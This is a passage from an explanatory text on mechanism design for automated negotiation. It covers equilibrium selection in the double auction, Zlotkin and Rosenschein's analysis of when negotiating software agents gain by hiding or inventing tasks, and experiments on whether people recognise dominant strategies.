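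In one equilibrium, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. (Sellers with costs above 3/4 and buyers with values below 1/4 cannot trade at a profit and quote their true figures.) To check the seller's strategy, suppose the buyer follows this formula, so that its bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises its asking price *a* slightly, it gains half the increase on every trade that still takes place, which are those with bids between *a* and 3/4. But it loses the trades in which the bid was only just above *a*, each of which was worth *a* − *c* to the seller. At the best asking price the gain and loss are equal, so (3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *c*, which gives *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A similar calculation confirms the buyer's strategy.

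The bid reaches the asking price exactly when *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. The difference *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d* for positive *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This is about 84% of the 1/6 that the traders would gain if they made every worthwhile trade. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones. Trade occurs exactly when it would under the best voluntary protocol, so no voluntary protocol has a better equilibrium in this environment. This result is special to evenly spread values and costs. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) shows that for almost all other beliefs, the equilibria it studies fall short of the best possible.

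In another protocol, the seller names a single price, which the buyer can accept or refuse. The buyer accepts any price below its value, so the seller's best price is (1 + *c*)/2. The average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the possible total. The double auction is more efficient if both protocols are judged by these equilibria.

### Many equilibria under the same rules

The double auction has other equilibria, however, including one for each price *x* between 0 and 1. In this equilibrium, sellers with costs up to *x* ask *x* and all other sellers ask 1, while buyers with values of at least *x* bid *x* and all others bid 0. A seller who asks more than *x* will not trade, and one who asks less only lowers its own price. The same reasoning applies to buyers. The average gain is *x*(1 − *x*)/2. In another equilibrium, the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, so they never trade. Neither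 can gain by changing its strategy alone, because it could trade only at a price that leaves it no profit.

| Protocol and strategies | When they trade | Average gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction, truthful bids (not an equilibrium) | *v* > *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Double auction, single price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 1/8 | 75% |
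| Double auction, single price of 1/10 | *c* ≤ 1/10 ≤ *v* | 9/200 | 27% |
| Double auction, no-trade equilibrium | Never | 0 | 0% |
| Seller names a price | *v* ≥ (1 + *c*)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The comparison with the seller's single offer therefore depends on which equilibrium the traders play. Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1987), in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that the equilibria of the double auction range from the best possible to worthless. They concluded that equilibrium theory gives no basis for recommending the protocol, and called this a "strong indictment" of the theory as it stood. The 1989 version, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, describes two infinite families of equilibria, one with smooth strategies and one with strategies that change in steps, like the single-price ones above.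 As a possible solution, it suggests that real bargainers might keep to linear strategies.

### Ways of dealing with several equilibria

One response is to judge each protocol by its best equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite do this when they rank the double auction above all other bargaining games. This is reasonable if somebody can recommend strategies to the agents beforehand, because no agent gains by being the only one to ignore the recommendation. The revelation principle also makes this comparison easy. But a direct protocol built to reproduce a good equilibrium may have bad equilibria of its own, so the best equilibrium shows only what a protocol could achieve.

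A more cautious designer can look for rules under which every equilibrium is good. Eric Maskin worked out when such rules exist. Full implementation means that a protocol's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the designer wants. In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives the example of an energy authority that has to choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their preferences depend on which of two states the world is in, and the authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

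| State | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas | Oil |
| 2 | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear | Gas |

If the authority asks them for the state and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice always answers 2, because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always answers 1. The authority gets the fuel it wants only half the time. In Maskin's protocol, Alice chooses Top or Bottom and Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas. Each state has only one equilibrium, and it gives the outcome the authority wants.

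Maskin showed that full implementation is possible only if the designer's goal satisfies a condition called monotonicity. If the designer wants outcome *a* in one state, and *a* does not fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking when the state changes, monotonicity requires that the designer still want *a*. Maskin changes the example to show why this is needed. Alice now ranks gas first and oil second in both states, and only her order of coal and nuclear power differs, while Bob's ranking stays the same. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Any protocol that achieves this must have an equilibrium that gives oil in state 1. The same strategies are also an equilibrium in state 2, because Bob's preferences have not changed and the only fuel Alice prefers to oil is still gas. She can't get gas by deviating, since otherwise the strategies would not have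 been an equilibrium in state 1. Oil therefore remains an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the authority doesn't want it.

With three or more agents, monotonicity is also sufficient if the designer accepts any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first. A third agent helps because the protocol has to penalise anyone who deviates, and with only two agents it can be hard to tell which one did. In Maskin's setting, the agents know each other's preferences. Other theorists extended the approach to private information, and Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava found a way to modify the double auction so that all its equilibria are as efficient as incentives allow. Designers who follow this approach still assume that agents play some equilibrium, but they don't need to know which one.

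A designer who keeps the original rules can use experiments to help decide which equilibrium to expect. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments with the double auction in which people captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports that people's bids and asking prices over 50 rounds agreed well with the linear equilibrium. These results make the 84% figure more credible as a forecast for people in similar experiments, but programs may be built to behave differently.

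### Can a computer system select the equilibrium?

Binmore and Vulkan believed that most of the difficulty of selecting an equilibrium disappears when the players are programs. They gave three reasons. The system can sometimes choose an equilibrium. Refinements, the theories economists use to narrow down the equilibria, have a firmer basis because a program is a definite model of a player. Where mathematical analysis fails, a computer can search for an equilibrium numerically.

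The argument that the system can choose the equilibrium works well when a single owner controls all the agents. British Telecom could have given every department's agent the linear strategies and expected to realise 84% of the possible gains in our example. The argument is weaker when rival firms build the agents, because they may disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the linear equilibrium, buyers and sellers each gain 9/128 (about 0.070) on average. If everyone used a single price of 1/3 instead, buyers would gain 2/27 (about 0.074), although the total gain would fall. Sellers would gain 2/27 at a price of 2/3. If a buyer's agent is programmed for a price of 1/3 and a seller's for 2/3, each plays its part in a different equilibrium, but the bid never reaches the asking price and they never trade.

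The selection problem also arises when the agents are learning programs. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied agents that separate developers train before the agents meet. In one of their games, the two agents receive 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent trained to maximise the total will choose B, while one trained to help the worse-off player will choose S. Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods designed to produce cooperation failed in such games when the agents could not change their idea of a fair outcome. Agents that could switch between several ideas of fairness cooperated considerably more often, but this flexibility can make them easier to exploit.

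The argument about refinements concerns what would happen after a deviation. Many equilibria hold only because each player expects a certain response if it deviates. When a person makes an irrational move, it is unclear what others should expect next, whereas a program's code determines what it will do in every situation. This helps only if the other agents know the code, and a firm has good reason to keep its negotiating program secret. Refinements may also leave too many equilibria. Leininger and colleagues report that all the step-shaped equilibria they found pass a standard test of whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes by the players. Binmore and Vulkan themselves note that several equilibria remain in bargaining models even under a refined definition.

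Numerical search can find an equilibrium, but two firms with different search methods may find different ones. Solving such games by hand presents a similar problem. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, computing all the equilibria of games like the double auction is not easy, so analysts often look only for those of a convenient form, such as linear ones. Without experimental support, the linear equilibrium could be prominent simply because analysts chose to look for it. Binmore and Vulkan's case is therefore convincing for a company's internal system, or for a market whose operator can get all agent makers to adopt the same strategies, but much less convincing for an open market.

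### What the agents have to know and compute

The formulas 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and 2*v*/3 + 1/12 are an equilibrium only if each trader believes that the other's cost or value is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each must also expect the other to hold the matching belief, because the other's strategy depends on it. Binmore and Vulkan say that an agent would ideally learn these probabilities by watching others play, and try to predict what its opponents know about the probabilities and about its own knowledge. They set this problem aside by assuming that the probabilities are common knowledge, meaning everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

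A protocol that asks for truthful reports still depends on shared beliefs. In the direct version of the double auction, a pair trades if the reported value exceeds the reported cost by at least 1/4, at a price of (*v* + *c* + 1/2)/3. Suppose a buyer with a value of 1 is sure that the seller's cost is 0 and will be reported truthfully. The buyer would pay 1/2 after a truthful report, but could report 1/4 and still get the object for 1/4. The designer worked out the pricing rule for one set of beliefs, so truthful reporting may not be an equilibrium when agents hold others. Researchers in robust mechanism design look for protocols that depend less on such assumptions.

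Somebody also has to find the equilibrium. In the double auction, the buyer's best strategy depends on the seller's and vice versa, so both have to be found together, which is unusually easy when values are evenly spread. An agent maker who can't solve the problem might copy a published solution or let the agent learn from experience. Few participants in the laboratory experiments are likely to have solved for an equilibrium, but their bids came close to the linear one.

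## How do the rules influence the agents that people build?

When rival firms build the agents, nobody can dictate the agents' strategies. A protocol designer can influence them only indirectly, by choosing rules that make it profitable for each firm to build the kind of agent the designer wants. Rosenschein and Zlotkin developed this idea in their 1993 lecture and in a book, *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They compare it to the way laws steer people's behaviour.

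When the firms' engineers meet to agree on rules, the researchers' task is to tell them what properties each protocol has, including whether an agent can gain by lying. In a *Boston Globe* article mentioned in the lecture, Michael Schrage wrote about scheduling programs that might invent an appointment to force a meeting to a time that suits their owner. Rosenschein and Zlotkin reply that the rules can sometimes make such a lie pointless, as the second-price rule did for lies in the telephone carriers' bids. They wanted to do the same for agents that negotiate over how to divide work.

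### Tasks, deals and utility

In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) formally define a task-oriented domain as a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function *c*. For any finite set of tasks *X*, *c*(*X*) is the cost for one agent to complete them all. The function is the same for every agent, doing nothing costs nothing, and extra tasks never lower the cost. Each agent starts with its own set of tasks and could complete them alone. The agents never interfere with each other, but they may save work by exchanging tasks, as two parents do when they share the drive to school.

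Suppose there are two agents with task sets *T*₁ and *T*₂. A deal is a new division of the tasks, (*D*₁, *D*₂), that covers everything in *T*₁ and *T*₂. The conflict deal is what happens if they fail to agree, which is that each carries out its own original tasks. An agent's utility from a deal is the work that the deal saves it:

utilityᵢ = *c*(*T*ᵢ) − *c*(*D*ᵢ).

The conflict deal has a utility of zero for both agents, so neither accepts a deal that would give it less than zero.

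Many deals may be better than conflict for both agents, and they have to settle on one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study protocols with an equilibrium in which the agents choose the deal that maximises the product of their utilities. If several deals have the same product, the agents take the one with the largest sum, and any remaining tie is broken at random. Maximising the product favours even divisions. For example, savings of 3 and 3 have a product of 9, compared with 5 for savings of 5 and 1. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that, under certain assumptions about the available deals, maximising the product is the only solution that satisfies five conditions for a fair bargain. One condition is that agents in identical positions gain equally.

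In one protocol of this kind, both agents propose a deal at the same time. In each later round, an agent must either repeat its last proposal or offer the other agent something better. They reach agreement when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither concedes in a round, they get the conflict deal. In the equilibrium strategy, the agent less willing to risk conflict makes the next concession, and these concessions lead to the deal with the largest product of the two agents' utilities.

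### The postmen and the hidden letter

Two agents are postmen who start at a post office on a ring road. The road is 8 units long and has seven other stops, one unit apart and numbered 1 to 7 in order. Agent 1 has letters for stops 1 and 5, and agent 2 has a letter for stop 4. They may exchange letters before setting out, carrying letters takes no effort, and both must return to the post office. Without an exchange, each would travel 8 units. Agent 1 would go all the way round, and agent 2 would go halfway round and either continue or turn back.

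Neither agent can see into the other's sack, so each first announces which letters it has. The agents then negotiate as if the announcements were true. Suppose both are honest and the rules allow only a fixed division of the letters. One agent must travel 8 units to visit stop 4 and therefore saves nothing, so the product of the agents' savings is zero for every acceptable deal. The agents therefore choose the deal with the largest sum of savings, in which one agent delivers everything and the other stays at the post office. A coin toss determines who goes, so each agent expects to travel 4 units.

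Now suppose agent 1 hides its letter for stop 1 and announces only the one for stop 5. It appears to need only 6 units on its own, going to stop 5 and back the short way, so it cannot be expected to accept a deal in which it travels 8. Agent 2 has to visit stop 4 and can deliver to stop 5 on the same trip, so the deal with the largest sum gives agent 2 both letters. Agent 2 travels 8 units, as it would have done alone. Agent 1 delivers the hidden letter itself and travels only 2. The lie halves agent 1's expected journey and raises the total distance from 8 to 10.

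A change in the rules removes the gain. Instead of dividing the letters, the agents now negotiate over a lottery in which one of them delivers all the announced letters and the other delivers none. The only thing left to negotiate is *p*, the probability that agent 1 has to make the deliveries. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of the two agents' announced tasks if each worked alone, and let *t* be the cost of all the announced tasks together. On average, agent 1 appears to save *a* − *pt* and agent 2 saves *b* − (1 − *p*)*t*. These savings add up to *a* + *b* − *t* whatever *p* is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

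*p* = (*t* + *a* − *b*) / 2*t*.

If both agents are honest, *a*, *b* and *t* are all 8, so *p* is 1/2 and each again expects to travel 4 units. If agent 1 hides the letter for stop 1, *a* falls to 6 and *p* is (8 + 6 − 8)/16 = 3/8. With probability 3/8, agent 1 travels round the whole ring and delivers the hidden letter on the way. With probability 5/8, it escapes the announced letters but still has to make the 2-unit trip to stop 1. Its expected distance is

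3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25,

which is more than the 4 units it would expect if it told the truth. Hiding the letter for stop 5 instead would be worse still, because *p* would fall to 1/8 but the hidden trip would be 6 units long, for an expected distance of 6.25.

Under the fixed division, a small change in the announcement moves all the work to the other agent. Under the lottery, the same change lowers the liar's share of the announced work only from 4 units to 3, and the hidden trip adds an average of 1.25 units to its work.

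### Phantom and decoy letters

An agent can also invent tasks. An invented task is a decoy if the agent can create it on demand, as when a postman quickly writes and addresses a piece of junk mail, and a phantom if the agent cannot produce it when asked.

An agent can gain by inventing phantom letters when the rules require a fixed division. Suppose both postmen have letters for two houses, one 2 units from the post office and the other 1 unit away on a different road. Each would travel 6 units alone. If both are honest, a coin toss sends one to the far house and the other to the near one, so each expects to travel 3 units. Suppose instead that agent 1 claims to have another letter, for a house 3 units beyond the near one. That trip would take 8 units, so agent 2 will not agree to make it. Agent 1 therefore has to take that road, along with the letters for the near house, and agent 2 goes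 to the far house. Agent 1 delivers the real letters at the near house and turns back, so it travels only 2 units, and agent 2 cannot find out.

This lie fails under the all-or-nothing lottery. Agent 1 would have to travel 12 units to deliver its announced letters alone, so the lottery gives it all the deliveries with probability (12 + 12 − 6)/24 = 3/4. Even though it skips the phantom house, its expected distance rises from 3 units to 4.5. With probability 1/4, agent 2 has to make all the deliveries instead, and the lie is exposed when it asks for the missing letter.

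Decoys are harder to deal with, as another example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein shows. The post office is now on a ring road 7 units long, with six other stops spaced one unit apart. A short cut of 2 units connects the post office with stop 3, and there is a house halfway along it. Agent 1 has letters for stops 3 to 6 and could deliver them alone in 6 units by using the short cut. Agent 2 has letters for stops 1 and 2, which would take it 4 units. One agent could deliver everything by going round the ring in 7 units. If both are honest, *p* is 9/14 and agent 1 expects to travel 4.5 units.

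Agent 1 claims to have a letter for the house on the short cut, but the letter is a worthless decoy. Agent 1 would pass this house anyway, so its own distance remains 6 units. But an agent that delivers everything would have to make a special trip to the house, which raises the total from 7 units to 9. *p* becomes 11/18. If agent 1 has to deliver everything, it ignores the decoy and travels 7 units, so its expected distance falls to about 4.28 units. Agent 2's expected distance rises from 2.5 units to 3.5, because when it makes the deliveries it also has to take the decoy to the house.

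Agent 1 can tell this lie without knowing exactly which letters agent 2 has. The formula for *p* can also be written as 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2*t*. If agent 1 would travel further alone than agent 2, *p* is above 1/2, and anything that increases *t* without changing *a* brings *p* closer to 1/2. Agent 1 can therefore add decoys along its own route. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that such a lie may help the agent and never harms it.

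### Which lies pay under which rules

The short cut matters because of its effect on the cost function. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three increasingly restrictive conditions on this function:

- A domain is subadditive if combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*). This holds for postmen who must return to the post office. It can fail if they may stop at their last delivery. Two houses one unit away in opposite directions would then cost 1 unit each, but 3 units together.
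- A domain is concave if additional tasks never add more cost to a larger set than to a smaller set contained within it. If *X* is part of *Y*, then *c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*). The short-cut example breaks this condition, because the house on the short cut adds nothing to agent 1's letters but 2 units to all the letters together. The condition holds for postmen if the road network has no loops. It also holds for agents that query a shared database and can reuse each other's results.
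- A domain is modular if the only saving comes from tasks that both sets contain: *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) = *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*) − *c*(*X* ∩ *Y*). An example is sending faxes when the sender pays for each connection and can then transmit any number of pages.

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The rules can allow a fixed division of tasks (a "pure deal"), an all-or-nothing lottery, or any lottery that decides which agent gets which part of a division (a "mixed deal"). The table lists the lies that benefit an agent in some two-agent encounters when the other agent is honest.

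| What the agents may agree on | Subadditive domain | Concave domain | Modular domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden, phantom, decoy | Hidden |
| All-or-nothing lottery | Decoy; phantom if there is no penalty | None | None |
| Any lottery over a division | Hidden, decoy; phantom if there is no penalty | Hidden | Hidden |

The main theorem covers the all-or-nothing lottery in concave domains. If the agents settle on the lottery that maximises the product of their utilities, neither can gain by lying, even by combining hidden, phantom and decoy tasks. The argument for decoys starts from each agent's apparent saving, (*a* + *b* − *t*)/2, where *a* is the work in the liar's declared tasks, *b* is the work in the honest agent's, and *t* is the work in both sets combined. A decoy raises *a*, but in a concave domain it cannot raise *t* by more than that, because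 the combined tasks include the liar's own. The honest agent therefore saves at least as much as it would without the decoy. All the real work must still be done, so the two agents together cannot save more than before, and therefore the liar cannot either.

Allowing a wider choice of lotteries can give agents a reason to lie. Suppose there are six houses, each one unit from the post office on its own road. Agent 1 has letters for all but one of them, and agent 2 has letters for all but a different one. If both are honest, each expects to travel 6 units. Now suppose agent 1 hides a letter for a house that agent 2 must also visit. If the rules allow any lottery, the agents may agree to split the houses into a group of two, which includes that house, and a group of four, and to give agent 1 the smaller group with probability 3/4. Agent 1 can then often deliver the hidden letter without travelling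 further, and its expected distance falls to 5.5 units. Under an all-or-nothing lottery, the same lie would raise it to about 6.17. A designer who wants honest agents may therefore have to forbid deals that look harmless.

### What the theorem secures

The theorem holds for every pair of task sets in a concave domain, so an agent maker doesn't need to estimate which tasks the other agent is likely to have. The linear equilibrium of the double auction depended on such beliefs. The lottery also achieves full efficiency without outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its conditions do not hold here. Both postmen know the map, and a given trip takes the same amount of work for each of them. Only the contents of the sacks are private, and an agent that lies about them may have to do extra work.

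These advantages depend on the environment as much as on the rules. A new road that closes a loop can make the postmen's domain no longer concave, and agents may then start to benefit from decoys even under the same protocol. The firms at the meeting would have to know the cost function well enough to classify it, and the agents would have to be able to calculate it. The proofs assume exact costs, but finding the shortest round trip through many addresses is a hard problem.

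The theorem also assumes that agents care only about their average cost and that they keep to the deal. In the short-cut example, agent 2 could deliver its own letters in 4 units but has to travel at least 7 if it loses the lottery, so it would then prefer to withdraw. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that somebody can enforce a deal once it is public. Somebody would also have to enforce a penalty for phantom tasks.

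The bargaining rules still rely on an assumption about behaviour, because they produce the deal with the largest product only if the agents use the equilibrium strategy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge that nobody can compel a firm to build this strategy into its agent. They propose to offer it as a service, with a proof that no firm would gain by using another strategy while its rivals keep to this one. They also accept protocols with several equilibria, because the firms can choose a strategy together when they choose the rules. This seems more plausible here than in the double auction, since the product rule divides the savings equally and no firm has an obvious reason to hold out for a different equilibrium. However, the argument rests on proofs about makers that maximise their clients' utility, without tests on agents built by separate firms.

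### When actions have side effects

The theorem doesn't cover the scheduling program in Schrage's article. In a task-oriented domain every agent can always complete its own tasks, but people who want to hold the same meeting at different times have conflicting goals. A wider class, state-oriented domains, allows for such conflicts. In these domains an agent wants to bring the world into a certain state, and its actions may help or hinder the others. Rosenschein and Zlotkin acknowledge in the lecture that lying is harder to prevent in state-oriented domains.

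When an agent hides a goal, another agent may still achieve it by accident. This can't happen to a postman who hides a letter, because he always has to deliver it himself. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a case where it can. A husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she takes the car, she clears the garage for him, whether or not he has told her that he needs it.

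Zlotkin and Rosenschein give an example of such a lie using coloured blocks. Two agents want to rearrange several stacks, and each would need 8 operations alone, where an operation is picking up a block or putting one down. Together, they can satisfy both goals with 8 operations, or 4 each on average. Agent 1 wants a black block on top of a grey one in a particular place, but claims that any block underneath will do. Achieving the claimed goal alone would take only 2 operations, so agent 1 refuses to do more than that. Agent 2 does the other 6, which is fewer than the 8 it would need alone. Only one arrangement satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's claimed goal, and it is the one agent 1 really wanted. The lie benefits agent 1 under all four types of deal they consider, including lotteries.

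They report that they could not construct a protocol for state-oriented domains that makes honesty the best policy when agents' goals are private. They did find one for agents that know each other's goals but not how much each goal is worth to the other. Even then, the designer has to choose between the stricter of their two proposed protocols, which gives agents less reason to lie, and the more tolerant one, which is more efficient.

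## Can a protocol be judged with weaker assumptions about behaviour?

The all-or-nothing lottery removed the need to guess the other postman's letters, but both agents still had to use the equilibrium bargaining strategy. A second-price auction needs weaker assumptions because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, so the designer can predict the bids without assuming anything about what bidders expect of each other. Economists call a direct protocol strategy-proof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent. The designer still has to assume that each agent knows its own preferences and can see that no other report would serve it better.

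### How many protocols have dominant strategies?

Suppose nine people elect a chair, with one vote each. Four rank the candidates Ada, Ben, Cy, three rank them Ben, Ada, Cy, and two rank them Cy, Ben, Ada. If everyone votes for their favourite, Ada wins with four votes. The two who prefer Cy would do better to vote for Ben, who would then win with five. But if Ben's three supporters voted for Cy, those two would do better to vote for Cy too. Their best vote depends on how the others vote, so they have no dominant strategy.

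A different way of counting votes would not solve this, because dominant strategies are almost impossible to provide in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem applies if agents may rank the outcomes in any order, at least three outcomes can occur, and the protocol does not use randomness. If every agent then has a dominant strategy whatever its ranking, one agent is a dictator, meaning that the protocol always selects that agent's favourite among the possible outcomes.

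The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With only two candidates, voting for the one you prefer is dominant under majority rule. Drawing one ballot at random also makes honest voting dominant, although a candidate whom most voters dislike can then win. The theorem does not apply to auctions because bidders' preferences are restricted. Every bidder would rather win at a lower price, and none cares which rival wins if it loses. Preferences are similarly restricted in the Clarke–Groves protocol for the bridge, since people value money as well as the bridge.

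### Robustness to what agents believe

The economist Robert Wilson argued in a 1987 essay that game theory would become more useful as its models relied less on common knowledge among the players. Protocol designers now use "Wilson doctrine" for the view that good rules should not depend on fine details of the environment, such as the exact probabilities that agents assign to each other's values. The direct version of the double auction fails this standard because its pricing rule suits only one set of beliefs.

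Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris formalised the idea in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) by asking what a protocol can achieve in equilibrium whatever agents believe about each other's preferences, each other's beliefs, and so on. One of their results applies when each agent knows its own preferences and the designer wants a particular outcome, including payments, for every combination of preferences. In that case, a direct protocol achieves the designer's goal under all beliefs only if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

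This is because the possible beliefs include certainty. If a buyer is sure that the seller will report a cost of 0.3, truthful reporting has to be the buyer's best reply to 0.3. The same holds for every other report, so truthful reporting has to be best whatever the seller says, which makes it a dominant strategy. If agents' information also affects how much others value the outcome, as when one bidder has a private survey of an oil field, the requirement is weaker. Honesty then only has to be best for each agent when the others are honest, whatever their information is.

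Full robustness to beliefs can therefore be as demanding as dominance. Requiring dominance reduces the gains from trade between a buyer and a seller who receive no outside money. If honesty is dominant for the buyer, its report may affect whether it trades but not the price it pays when it does, since otherwise it would choose the report that gave the lowest price. The same holds for the seller, so the price cannot depend on either report and the designer has to set it in advance. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved a general version of this in 1987. When values and costs are evenly spread, the best fixed price is 1/2, which realises 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% in the linear equilibrium of the double auction.

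Traders no longer need particular beliefs to be honest, but the efficiency figure still depends on what the designer believes about the market. A designer who misjudged the market and fixed the price at 1/10 would realise only 27% of the gain.

### Do people recognise a dominant strategy?

Laboratory experiments can test the remaining assumption, that agents recognise what is in their interest. In an ascending (English) auction, the price rises and bidders drop out until one is left. Staying in until the price reaches one's value corresponds to bidding that value in a second-price auction, and both auctions should end at the same price. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, tested both with bidders who knew their own values, where a high value for one made high values for the others more likely. Prices in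 the ascending auctions closely matched the theory after a brief period of learning, but prices in the second-price auctions stayed above the predicted price, by 11% on average.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, gave business and economics students values between $0 and $28.30 and reported all the bids and values after each auction. With five bidders in a second-price auction, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below. With ten bidders, 58% were above. Most of the overbidding was a markup of about a dollar, whatever the bidder's value. Only two of 21 subjects bid exactly their value for at least the last five rounds. Some earlier experiments that reported bidders learning the dominant strategy, which is to bid their value, had prohibited bids above value.

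Kagel and Levin suggest that overbidding persists because it rarely costs bidders money. In auctions with five bidders, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so a given bidder had about a 5% chance of a loss per auction. Bidders who overbid and win usually still pay less than the item is worth to them, so they have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The bidder with the highest value won 79% of these second-price auctions, compared with 82% of the first-price ones. Theory predicts 100% for both. A designer who chose the second-price rule because honest bidding is the dominant strategy would have gained no efficiency from it here.

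Participants also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals uses a version of deferred acceptance. A computer sends each applicant to the first hospital on their list. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who go to the next hospital on their lists. An applicant loses nothing by listing an ambitious choice first, because if they are rejected, the next hospital treats them as if they had listed it first. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes this procedure as incentive compatible for all practical purposes, but notes that participants do not always recognise this.

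Such mistakes are hard to measure outside the laboratory because researchers can't see applicants' true preferences. Some could be detected in a match for graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, where applicants could rank the same place with and without a scholarship. Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues found that some applicants ranked the unfunded place higher. Few people prefer less money for the same place, so these rankings were probably misguided attempts at strategy. This method detects only one kind of mistake, so it can't show how common misreporting is overall. Alex Rees-Jones also found evidence of mistakes in the American residency match.

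Telling people that honesty is best may not convince them, and they sometimes have good reason to doubt it. When Google began selling advertisements by auction, it claimed that its design relied on Nobel Prize-winning economics, but *Designing Simple Mechanisms* reports that Google wrongly presented bidding one's value as a dominant strategy.

### Obviously dominant strategies

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) offers an explanation for why bidders do better in ascending auctions. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it and any alternative strategy call for different actions, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best possible outcome.

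Suppose an item is worth $10 to you. In an ascending auction at $8, leaving gains you nothing and staying until $10 gains you nothing at worst, so staying until $10 is obviously right. At $11, staying gains you nothing at best, so leaving is obviously right. In a second-price auction, a bid of $11 might win the item for $6, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $10 is at least as good, you have to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid. Li proves that a person who knows which outcomes each action can lead to, but cannot make such case-by-case comparisons, can recognise the obviously dominant strategies and no others.

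These strategies also protect agents against a dishonest designer. The seller who set her reserve price after reading the sealed bids could take nearly all of the winner's profit. In an ascending auction, a bidder can do no better than stay until the price reaches its value for the item, even if the seller has invented the other bidders, though they may raise the price it pays.

Li tested the theory on 144 students in 36 groups of four. Each task had an ordinary strategy-proof version and an obviously strategy-proof one, and 18 groups played each version for ten rounds, compared with only two groups per auction type in the 1987 experiment. The first task compared second-price and ascending auctions. The second added a random surcharge of up to $3 to the price, so that neither version would be familiar. In the third, students either ranked four cash prizes or took turns choosing from those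 left. The auction figures below are the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone used the dominant strategy.

| Task and measure | Rounds | Ordinary version | Obvious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, average gap | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, average gap | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, average gap | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
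| Auction with surcharge, average gap | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prizes, games with the wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Prizes, games with the wrong outcome | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The gaps in the second-price auctions are large compared with the expected earnings of a winner who bid correctly, which are only about $4. Higher stakes didn't help in the prize task. When another 404 students played it once, for prizes twelve times as large, 40% of the ranking games and 8% of the turn-taking games ended in the wrong outcome.

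Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, questioned whether obviousness accounts for the difference between the auctions. They repeated the comparison and added three intermediate formats. Letting people bid step by step, which makes the dominant strategy obvious in theory, had no significant effect. Almost all the improvement came from differences in the feedback bidders received, which Li's theory treats as irrelevant.

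In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) consider turn-taking too easy to be a good test. They used a problem in which two people divide 20 units, such as two teaching assistants sharing 20 hours of tutoring. Each person has an ideal amount and loses a point for every unit above or below it. Under the rule they studied, both get 10 if their ideals are on the same side of 10. Otherwise the person whose ideal is closer to 10 gets that amount, and the other gets the rest. With ideals of 17 and 5, for example, they get 15 and 5.

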